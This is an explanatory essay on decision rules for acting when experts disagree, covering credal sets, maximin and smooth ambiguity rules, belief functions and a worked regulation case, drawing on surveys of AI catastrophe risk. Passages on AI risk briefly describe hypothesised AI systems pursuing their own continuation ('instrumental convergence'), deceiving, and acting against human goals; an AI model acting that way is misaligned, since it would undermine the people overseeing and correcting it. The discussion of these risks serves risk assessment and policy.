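# Decision rules for acting when experts will not agree

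## When experts will not converge, and a worked case

Many public decisions depend on the probability of some bad event, such as a climate tipping point, a banking crisis, or a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Decision makers usually ask experts for that probability. If the experts roughly agree, decision makers can use the standard method of economics and statistics, which is to settle on one probability and choose the option with the best result on average. But sometimes one competent expert's estimate is a hundred times another's, even though both have read the same papers, and decision makers must choose before anyone could show which expert is right.

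Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have worked out rules for acting when experts disagree, and these rules can recommend different options from the same estimates. Some guard against the worst estimate. Others favor a policy that does tolerably well whichever expert is right, or give each camp a weight or a share of the budget. Some people think the standard method needs no replacement and a careful average of the estimates is enough. A decision maker first has to know whether the disagreement will last, since a dispute that an afternoon's discussion would settle needs no special rule.

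### Disagreement that outlasts the deadline

Much expert disagreement can be removed. Some of it comes from wording. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) discusses two groups whose estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI differed 250-fold, and suggests that imprecise terms may explain part of such gaps. Other disagreement comes from uneven knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AI systems would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps learning them would make these respondents worry more, but it could also be that people who already worry are more likely to read about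 the subject.

The disagreement that remains after that is harder to resolve. Experts with the same facts can use different models of how a system works, different reference classes (the past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate), and different standards of evidence. For instance, they may differ on how far to trust a long theoretical argument that has no track record. When such differences occur together, so that two groups' estimates differ on many questions at once, the groups have different worldviews.

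Robert Aumann proved that rational agents must hold identical estimates if they start from identical prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this theorem does little to resolve disagreement in practice, because the assumption of identical priors is doubtful and it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. Experts with different worldviews have different priors almost by definition.

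Disagreement is "irreducible" here if it would remain at the deadline for a decision even after the parties had agreed on definitions, pooled their data and talked the matter through. The truth may still be knowable, and the same dispute can be irreducible for a law due next spring but tractable for a review in ten years. The disagreement also doesn't excuse anyone from deciding. *Big bang, low bar* argues that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, imprecise and contested probabilities are all there is to work with.

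In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) offer a useful way to tell which kind of dispute a decision maker faces. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values, then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. Only 26% of the pairs about AI and human relationships conflicted, compared with 82% of those about existential risk, so the disagreement over existential risk is mostly real.

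The pairing of Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, shows where it comes from. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and they agree on the present state of the technology. They part over how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. LeCun reasons from the history of technology, in which countermeasures have followed each breakthrough. Yampolskiy reasons from complex software, which nobody has kept free of bugs indefinitely. (These are arguments made in public on one podcast, and people's private reasons may differ.)

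Disputes over forecasts and causes are in principle open to evidence, but the evidence may arrive only with the event. So the type of premise does not settle the matter, and it helps to put some further checks to the experts:

- Give everyone the same question, with the event, the date and the assumed policy spelled out. If the estimates close up, the dispute was about words.
- Look for the root. Koçak and colleagues call a divergence derivative if it would disappear once another one was resolved. Ask each expert to grant the other side's root premise and estimate again. If the gap stays, its source lies somewhere else, quite possibly in priors or standards of evidence.
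- Ask what observation would change each expert's estimate, by how much, and when anyone could have it. If the answer is "none", or a date after the deadline, the disagreement is irreducible for this decision.
- See what earlier exchanges achieved. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had run joint studies with intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated. Discussion is worth trying, but a decision maker should not plan on it producing agreement.

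Differences in risk tolerance can be mistaken for disagreement about probabilities, so they deserve a separate check. People who review biology projects for possible misuse can reach radically different conclusions about the same project, even after group discussion, according to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. Some of this disagreement comes from gaps in knowledge, which better background material could narrow, and some comes from different tolerance for risk. Two reviewers with different risk tolerance may agree on the probability of harm and still reach different conclusions, so averaging their probabilities would not resolve the disagreement.

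### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest recent attempt to bring AI experts' estimates together. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

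The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy, which is a much lower bar than extinction. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments, both fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

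MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, concludes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks for governing risk. But the 10% is an average over experts who disagreed. Typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, two levels below catastrophic, while experts "diverge sharply", in the words of Saeri and colleagues, on the probability of catastrophic harm. The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, expresses uncertainty about the panel's mean. It doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed, because a mean can be quite precise even when individual estimates differ widely.

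Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical base rate, including dangerous capabilities, concentration of power, and misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals). The experts' written comments on misalignment suggest why. One expected AI models by 2030 to complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought a catastrophe quite likely if nothing changed. Another expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller failures. A third doubted that existing tools could form goals of their own. These experts understand the technology differently, and their differences remained after three rounds of reading each other's views. Some other disagreements look resolvable. For example, one expert asked whether the study was counting the absolute harm from a flawed medical formula or its harm relative to that of whatever would replace it. The organisers could have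 settled this in a sentence.

The panel was also not a neutral sample. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events; one used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Opinions have also changed since the ratings closed. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This suggests serious concern, but it can't be used in a calculation without a number.

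### Probability, expected loss and pooling

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). For dice, it describes how often a result comes up, but for an event without precedent it can only describe confidence. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% probability is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 25 of the 100 balls are red. In this section, a "view" means one expert's estimate, or the estimate of a group who reason alike.

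The expected loss under a given view is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability under that view. A 3% chance of losing 1,000, with a 97% chance of losing nothing, has an expected loss of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. This is the average loss per gamble over a long run of such gambles.

Pooling means turning several views into one probability. The simplest way is a weighted average,

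p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ to pₙ are the views and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Take two views of 0.1% and 25% with equal weights. The pooled figure is 12.55%, exactly the figure that two experts in perfect agreement on 12.55% would produce, so anyone who sees only the average cannot tell a consensus from a 250-fold dispute. The high view also does nearly all the work. If the sceptic's estimate fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the average would move only from 12.55% to 12.50%.

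The result also depends on the averaging formula. Statisticians sometimes average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 1.8% for the same two views. The two results differ by a factor of seven, but both calculations are correct, so someone has to choose which formula to use.

Even a single expert's estimate may not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three faces nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and the visible faces suggest a best guess of one in three. He proposes that experts split their confidence in the same way, into certainty that a catastrophe will come, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could then stand for shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or for shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996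 from an expert who knows almost nothing. A government might reasonably act on the first estimate but fund research in response to the second.

### The worked case

A small example makes it possible to compare decision rules on fixed numbers. A government must choose how to regulate a new technology. A catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and three views put its probability at 0.1%, 3% and 25%. There are three options:

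- No new rules, which cost nothing and leave the risk as it is.
- Testing duties for developers, which cost 10 and halve the risk.
- Strict limits on the technology, which cost 60 and remove four fifths of the risk.

If p is the probability of catastrophe without new rules, the expected losses are 1,000p for no new rules, 10 + 500p for testing duties and 60 + 200p for strict limits. The table gives the results, with the lowest loss in each column in bold.

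| Option | View of 0.1% | View of 3% | View of 25% | Equal-weight average (9.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | **1** | 30 | 250 | 93.7 |
| Testing duties | 10.5 | **25** | 135 | **56.8** |
| Strict limits | 60.2 | 66 | **110** | 78.7 |

Each view favours a different option. Setting the formulas equal in pairs gives the thresholds at which the choice changes. No new rules is best below 2%, testing duties from 2% to 16.7%, and strict limits above that. A disagreement affects the choice only if the experts' estimates fall on different sides of a threshold. Experts at 3% and 15% differ fivefold, but both would choose testing duties, so the government does not need to resolve their disagreement. Experts at 1.5% and 2.5% are much closer but would choose differently.

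Averaging the three views with equal weights favours testing duties, and this choice is fairly robust to changes in the weights. If the two lower views split the remaining weight equally, the 25% view can have any weight from about 2% to about 64% without changing the choice. The choice is less robust under log-odds averaging, which gives 2.1%, barely over the threshold. With only the two extreme views, the log-odds average falls to 1.8%, which favours no new rules.

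The figures are invented, except for 0.1% and 25%, which follow the estimates of sceptical and concerned forecasters in a published study. Lohn's 250-fold gap comes from the same two estimates. The halving of the risk is also invented, but it is not far from the Delphi panel's expectation that pragmatic mitigations would cut the risk posed by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. The case is easier than real ones in one respect, because its three experts agree on what each policy costs and how well it works.

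A government in this position should first build the set of probability distributions it is unwilling to rule out. It should then choose a rule for acting on that set, and check whether an alternative, such as weighting the worldviews or maximising expected value, would serve it better. Once it has made a provisional choice, it can ask whether waiting for more evidence is worth the delay. It also has to guard against manipulation, because an expert who knows the rule can work out which estimate would tip the decision.

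## Turning divergent estimates into a set of probabilities

A decision maker who does not want to pick one expert or average the estimates can keep them all in a set of probabilities. The set contains every distribution the decision maker is unwilling to rule out. Philosophers and statisticians call it a credal set and the general approach imprecise probability, though some of them object that a rational person's probabilities should be precise. In the worked case, the government starts with estimates of 0.1%, 3% and 25% for the probability of catastrophe.

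Experts can also give ranges. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows an assessor to state only that a probability is below 5%. This means the assessor expects that a precise estimate would fall in that range if they took the time to work it out.

Write S for the set and L(a, p) for the expected loss of option a under view p. Four quantities then describe the disagreement:

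lower probability of an event A = min p(A), upper probability = max p(A),

lower expected loss of a = min L(a, p), upper expected loss = max L(a, p),

with each minimum and maximum taken over all p in S. In the worked case the probability of catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 25%. The expected loss runs from 1 to 250 for no new rules, from 10.5 to 135 for testing duties, and from 60.2 to 110 for strict limits.

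### Which views to admit

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007) that precaution works better as a guide to belief than to action. Under his ecumenical principle, a precautionary appraisal should consider every expert view, not only the most influential ones. He opposes combining the views because a pooled probability can look much more precise than the evidence behind it. Instead, he works with beliefs that have no probabilities attached. A decision maker must believe what every expert believes, may believe what some experts believe, and must not believe what no expert believes.

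One reply is that a set of probabilities serves the principle better. Suppose two equally reliable doctors put the probability that a treatment works at 30% and 90%. An average of 60% would hide the gap, which is Peterson's worry. But under his own rule, if one doctor believes the treatment works and the other believes it doesn't, the decision maker may adopt either belief, and so ignore an expert whom the principle requires them to consider. Keeping both 30% and 90% avoids this and also shows how confident each doctor is.

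The reply seems right, but someone still has to decide who counts as an expert, and that decision can determine the policy. If the government leaves out the 25% view, testing duties have a lower expected loss than strict limits under both remaining views, so it can rule out strict limits. If it leaves out the 0.1% view instead, it can rule out the option of no new rules in the same way.

Track records, the obvious criterion, are of little use for rare events and don't exist for unprecedented ones. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, studied how insurers use competing hurricane models. The standard record of hurricanes striking the US Atlantic coast has only about 300 storms, a third of them major. Different scoring rules can also favour different models. One popular rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the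 outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If no catastrophe occurs, the 0.1% estimate scores 0.000001 and the 3% estimate scores 0.0009. These scores differ by less than 0.001, although one estimate is thirty times the other.

That leaves the experts' reasoning. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, tell a story about a Mr. X who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. Two professors give New Jersey 85% and 90%, and they look equally sensible until Mr. X learns that the second is certain Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Anyone who had collected only the final probabilities would have missed this. It therefore helps to ask each expert for some related judgments as well, and a few working rules follow:

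- Decide which fields and methods qualify before seeing any estimates.
- Exclude a view only for a fault that would disqualify it whatever number it produced. In the hurricane example, modellers doubted one model because its builders had designed it for a different region. A high or low answer is not a fault of this kind.
- Look for distinct lines of reasoning. A set carries no weights, so ten experts at 3% add no more to it than one does, while a lone expert at 25% moves the upper bound by himself. (Some later rules cap the weight of any one expert.)
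- Consider adjusting a doubtful view before excluding it. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* treats the minimum of the experts' valuations as a prudent way to pool them, and lets the decision maker first shift the figures of an expert they partly distrust.

### What a set can decide by itself

Some options look bad whichever expert is right, and a set is enough to reject them. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several tests for this, using a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. There are six possible bets:

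| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 |
| E | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| F | 4.1 | −0.3 |

The tests get stricter from top to bottom:

| Test | An option survives if | Surviving bets |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | no rival does at least as well in every outcome and better in some outcome | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Interval dominance | its highest expected payoff is at least as high as every rival's lowest | A, B, C, E, F |
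| Maximality | no single rival is better under every view | A, B, C, E |
| E-admissibility | it is best under at least one view | A, B, C |

Bet D fails the second test because its expected payoff is at most 2.30, less than the 2.35 that E guarantees. Bet F passes that test but fails maximality, because A has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range. Bet E is maximal because no single bet has a higher expected payoff across the whole range, but at each probability in the range some other bet is better.

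Troffaes gives a reason to be suspicious of E. Choosing B with a 20% chance and C with an 80% chance gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whatever the coin's bias, which is more than E pays. No random choice among rivals can beat an E-admissible option in this way. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, so *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options first and then checking each of them for E-admissibility. The two tests always give the same result when there are only two options.

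In the worked case, each of the three options is best under one view, so all three pass every test. The set of probabilities can still rule out worse proposals. Suppose an official suggested a ban that cost 150 and removed nine tenths of the risk. Its expected loss would be 175 even under the 25% view, against 110 for strict limits, and the gap would be wider under the other two views. The government could reject the ban without deciding which expert to believe, but it would need another rule to choose among the original three options.

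### Whether to add mixtures

A mixture is a weighted average of views, so it gives a probability somewhere between them. A decision maker who adds mixtures to a set keeps the original views and all their averages, whereas pooling keeps only one average.

E-admissibility and maximality differ if the set contains only the 0.1% and 25% views. Having no new rules is best at 0.1%, and strict limits are best at 25%. Testing duties are best at neither, so they are not E-admissible. They are still maximal, because having no new rules is worse than testing duties at 25% and strict limits are worse at 0.1%. If the government adds every mixture of the two views, the set covers all probabilities from 0.1% to 25%. Testing duties then become E-admissible because they are best from 2% to 16.7%, which corresponds to giving the 25% view a weight of about 8% to 67%.

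It would be odd to reject testing duties. The argument against Troffaes's bet E doesn't apply to them, since no random choice between the other two options beats them under both views. Such a lottery would have to give strict limits a chance of at most 16% to match testing duties at 0.1%, but at least 82% to match them at 25%. It also seems strange to accept both 0.1% and 25% as possible while ruling out 5%. The philosopher Isaac Levi regarded any mixture as a permissible way to resolve a conflict between probabilities.

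Kyburg and Pittarelli disagree, and they have good examples. Suppose a manufacturer has biased a die to favour either "1" over "2" or "2" over "1". Mixing the two possibilities equally gives a fair die, even though everyone knows the die is biased. They accept that odds between the two extremes are reasonable for a single bet, but over a long series of bets only one of the extremes breaks even.

Mixing experts' probabilities can also destroy a judgment they share, such as that events are independent. Suppose two experts agree that successive tosses of a coin are independent, but one puts the chance of heads at 10% and the other at 50%. The equal mixture gives heads a 30% chance on each toss but gives two heads in a row a 13% chance, where independence would require 9%. Kyburg and Pittarelli show that an opponent can exploit odds like these with bets that have a positive expected profit at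 every chance of heads strictly between 10% and 50%.

Neither objection matters much for a one-off decision that depends on one probability, like the worked case, so the government should probably add the mixtures to its set. It should be more careful if it faces the same choice repeatedly, or if the policy depends on two risks that every expert considers independent.

### Ranking views by confidence

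So far, each view has been either in the set or out of it. But Bradley points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that most decision theories take the size of the set as given, even though somebody has to choose it. The philosopher Brian Hill's "confidence approach" deals with this by using several sets, one inside another. The narrowest set represents a precise claim that the decision maker holds with little confidence, and wider sets represent vaguer claims that deserve more confidence. The decision maker judges how much is at stake, decides how much confidence a decision of that importance requires, and uses the narrowest set that meets the requirement.

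Roussos and colleagues work through a simplified insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models put the probability between 0.61% and 0.92%. The insurer starts with the best-scoring model, at 0.70%, and adds the others in order of their scores. Using the first four models gives low confidence, using five to eight gives medium, and using nine or ten gives high. The insurer first set the threshold for high confidence at eight models, but raised it to nine because the eighth model was built for another region. The insurer considers the stakes moderately high and asks for medium confidence, which gives a range of 0.68% to 0.76%. Pricing at the top of that range gives a minimum premium of $5,760. Using the weighted average probability from all ten models would give $5,720. Doubling that probability for safety, a crude version of what some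 underwriters do, would give $6,440.

This approach keeps the estimate separate from the strength of the evidence for it. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* gives the example of new data on frequent, weak events, which could make experts more confident in a model without changing their best estimate. In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already grades its confidence in its findings, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, examine how those grades could be used in a formal decision model.

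This approach may help less with catastrophes. If the government trusts the 3% view most, the narrowest set contains only that view, under which testing duties are the best option. But a catastrophe would cost a hundred times as much as testing duties, and such high stakes call for the widest set, which rules out none of the three options. The government also needs some basis for ranking the views. If decision makers can't identify a best model or defend a statistical substitute for one, Roussos and colleagues recommend using the whole range.

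### Belief and Plausibility

Another approach is to ask experts for more than a probability. In his May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn splits an expert's confidence into a triplet [C, N, I], for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is C + I, the share of confidence that the evidence against a catastrophe does not rule out. Policymakers can get the triplet by asking for the usual probability and also how certain the expert is that the event will happen and how certain that it won't.

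Triplets could show what a disagreement is about. Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by ignoring I and taking C/(C + N). On this formula, sceptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.1%, and concerned experts with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 25%. Both groups would have the same Belief in a catastrophe and would differ only on how strong the case against it is and how much they think they know. Nobody has asked the two groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

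Lohn combines the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Either expert's evidence is then enough to support a catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, and Plausibility is 1.

If the experts are instead certain about the rest, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and they conflict. The calculation multiplies the shares pair by pair:

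- Both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest by dividing it by 1 − 0.29. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. This gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. The two rules nearly agree if the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable. Belief is then about 0.08 and Plausibility just under 0.6 under both rules.

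Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as independent sources, so their reasons for doubt add up. With no ignorance, it combines the worked case's extreme views of 0.1% and 25% into 0.03%, which is lower than even the sceptic's estimate. The rule is a poor choice for experts who have read the same papers. For them, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average and combines the estimates of the two 30%-reliable experts into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

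Lohn acknowledges that the choice of technique depends on how independent the sources are and why they conflict, that no technique is always best, and that some can produce paradoxical results. He adds that experts' triplets might be less accurate than their probabilities, which they have had more practice giving, and that both are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He also warns against always reading Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper probabilities, since combining conflicting evidence can make that interpretation invalid. The connection is close for a single triplet, because, as Kyburg and Pittarelli note, every belief function corresponds to a set of probabilities, mixtures included, and Belief is the lowest probability in that set. The two extra questions look worth asking in any case, but the combination rules look much less dependable.

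### Signs of a badly built set

It is a warning sign if a single view determines every result. The simplest check is to remove each view in turn and repeat the calculation. In the worked case, the 25% view sets the upper expected loss for every option, and removing it cuts the upper expected loss from having no new rules from 250 to 30. The view may still be correct, but the government should examine its reasoning more closely than that of any other view before relying on it.

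A set can also be too wide to rule out any option. Roussos and colleagues warn that large sets can make decision rules so cautious that insurers would turn away much of today's hurricane business, while small sets can miss real uncertainty. In the worked case, with mixtures included, any range that starts below 2% and ends above 16.7% rules out none of the three options. A range of 1% to 20% is therefore no more help in choosing among them than 0% to 100%. The government only needs to ask whether any estimate worth including is below 2%, and whether any is above 16.7%.

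Experts who can't agree on an estimate can sometimes still support a bound. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues collected probability intervals from 43 scientists for events such as major changes to the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. The intervals showed large uncertainty, but the researchers could still derive conservative lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the events. In the worked case, a lower bound of just over 2% would be enough to reject the option of no new rules, even if the experts agreed on nothing more precise.

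## Guarding against the worst estimate: maximin and smooth ambiguity rules

In the worked case, the set of probabilities left the government with three options. One family of rules chooses among them by giving extra weight to the views under which each option does badly. The mildest add a small penalty for disagreement between views. The most severe, maximin, ranks options only by their worst expected result. Much of the case for these rules goes back to a thought experiment about drawing coloured balls.

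### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a class of choices in which many reasonable people do not act as if they had a definite probability in mind. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, each red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws one ball from that urn, and wins $100 if the colour matches.

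Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A for either colour. No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on red from urn A must think red has less than a 50% chance in urn B. By the same reasoning, they must think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains the choice with a set of probabilities. The player knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider several and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the chance of red in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected payoff is $40 for a bet on either red or black, compared with $50 for either bet on urn A.

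A second version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if both bets also pay out on yellow, most people prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. These choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", which says that a prize two bets share should not affect the choice between them. A preference for known odds would explain the pattern. Red has a one in three chance, while black could have any chance from zero to two in three. When yellow also pays, black-or-yellow has a two in three chance, while the chance of red-or-yellow is unknown.

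Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose expected results vary less from one view to another. Ellsberg tried his urn bets on leading economists and statisticians, and some of them, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after seeing that they conflicted with Savage's principles. A minority deliberately chose the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. Their responses show that people can have considered attitudes to ambiguity that a single probability can't represent, but not that a government ought to be averse to it.

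### Maximin over a set of views

In the notation already used for the set of probabilities, maximin tells the government to

choose the option a with the smallest value of max L(a, p), taking the maximum over all p in S.

Gilboa and Schmeidler write the rule for gains. The value of an option f is

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taking the minimum over all P in C,

where u measures how good each outcome is, E_P is the average under the probability distribution P, and C is a set of such distributions. They proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet five conditions. Three of these are standard in decision theory: the preferences form a consistent ranking, they have no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world ranks at least as high. The other two are specific to this rule:

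- *Uncertainty aversion.* If a person is indifferent between two options, they find a random choice between them at least as good as either. Betting on red from urn B and betting on black from urn B are equally attractive, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.
- *Certainty independence.* Suppose a person prefers f to g. They must still prefer f after both options have been mixed, in the same proportions, with an outcome that doesn't depend on the unknown facts. Standard theory requires this for mixtures with any third option. That would rule out a preference for the coin toss, which works as a hedge, so Gilboa and Schmeidler require it only for constant outcomes.

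Adding the same fixed cost to every option therefore never changes a maximin choice. The theorem derives the set C from the person's preferences, and nothing in the proof requires C to match a set of estimates collected from experts. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that C can instead stand for the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their conditions then support an older rule by the statistician Abraham Wald, which minimises the worst expected loss.

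Under maximin, the government in the worked case chooses strict limits because their upper expected loss is 110, compared with 135 for testing duties and 250 for no new rules. It would make the same choice if it were certain that the 25% view was correct. The choice depends only on whether the highest estimate in the set is above 16.7%.

This protection can be expensive. Compared with testing duties, strict limits save 25 if the most alarmed expert is right, but cost 41 more under the 3% view and almost 50 more under the 0.1% view. A government might accept that if it could not recover from a catastrophe. In that case, though, the figure of 1,000 for the loss is probably too low, and raising it would be clearer than hiding the concern in the decision rule.

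An early precedent for maximin in climate policy came in 1997, when Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop considered two stylised experts, one expecting moderate damage from warming and the other catastrophic damage. *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2014) recounts their argument that a rational decision maker would follow the emissions path that was best under the catastrophic view. The possibility of later learning the true damage strengthened their conclusion.

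### Less extreme rules

A decision maker can soften maximin by also considering the best case. Economists call this the α-maxmin rule, and an early version comes from Leonid Hurwicz. Each option gets the score

α × (highest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected loss),

and the government picks the lowest score. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and measures pessimism, so that α = 1 gives maximin. In the worked case the scores are 1 + 249α for no new rules, 10.5 + 124.5α for testing duties and 60.2 + 49.8α for strict limits. Testing duties have the lowest score when α is between about 0.08 and 0.67.

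These are the same limits as for the weight on the 25% view in a mixture of the two extreme views. They match because every option gets worse as the probability of catastrophe rises, so α works like a weight on the highest estimate. In Ellsberg's urn, α can't be treated as a weight on one fixed estimate, because the worst mix for a bet on red is the best mix for a bet on black. The rule still ignores every view between the extremes, so removing the 3% view would not change any score.

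Ellsberg's own rule avoids this. It combines the worst case with a best estimate, whose weight ρ reflects the decision maker's confidence in it. If the government uses the equal-weight average of 9.4% as its best estimate, it should choose testing duties when ρ is above about 0.53 and strict limits when ρ is lower.

Another approach is to cap the weight on any one view. The government considers every weighting within the cap and judges each option by the worst of them. If the cap is one half, the worst weighting gives half to the 25% view and half to the 3% view. The expected losses are then 140 for no new rules, 80 for testing duties and 88 for strict limits, so testing duties are the best option. Strict limits become the best option again once the cap passes 62%. The rule is the same as taking the plain average when the cap is one third, and the same as maximin when the cap is 100%.

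The cap seems the easiest of these three adjustments to defend in public. It is much easier to explain a rule that no expert may supply more than half of the assessment than to explain why α should be 0.6 and not 0.7. Officials can also set the cap before they see any estimates.

### The solar research study

Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied a rule of this kind to real estimates. Sixteen leading European experts, surveyed in 2010 and 2011, estimated what solar electricity would cost in 2030 if European Union (EU) research spending stayed at about $165 million over five years, rose by 50%, or doubled. Each expert gave low, middle and high estimates of the cost, and the probability that it would fall below certain thresholds. Two experts' answers broke the laws of probability, which left 14 experts.

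The study valued the results using a model of the economy and energy system up to 2100. If solar power cost more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, the benefit to the EU was zero. The benefit was $3.7 billion at 7.5 cents, $51 billion at 5.5 cents and $112 billion at 4 cents. The researchers compared these benefits with the opportunity cost of the spending (what the money could have achieved elsewhere), which they assumed was four times the sum spent.

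They started from equal weights for all experts and then allowed other weightings within a certain distance. For N experts with weights w₁ to w_N, a weighting qualifies if

√[(w₁ − 1/N)² + … + (w_N − 1/N)²] ≤ b.

At b = 0 only equal weights qualify. With 14 experts, every weighting qualifies once b reaches 0.96. The parameter also limits the influence of groups, since the most weight that any k experts can have together is

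k/N + b√[k(N − k)/N], up to a maximum of 1.

Under this formula, a b of 0.25 limits any one expert to 31% of the weight but lets seven of the 14 together receive 97%. Even a fairly small b thus lets the decision maker almost ignore half the panel.

The table gives the expected payoff of each spending level, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the opportunity cost. The last two columns allow all weightings.

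| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 1.36 | −3.67 | 22.7 |
| 50% more | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Double | about 20 | −7.35 | 70.9 |

The most pessimistic expert expected practically no benefit from the spending, so each option's worst case is essentially the opportunity cost of its spending. Pure maximin would therefore keep spending at the current level, because that loses the least if research achieves nothing. Maximin favoured strict regulation in the worked case but favours inaction here, because it protects against the worst view of each option, which isn't always the same as precaution against the underlying problem.

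Athanassoglou and Bosetti used the α-maxmin rule to score each level of spending for every combination of α and b. Doubling spending scored best for almost all combinations. The current level scored best only when α and b were both very high. With no limit on the weights, the figures in the table imply that α would have to exceed about 0.93 for the current level to score best. The 50% increase was never the best choice.

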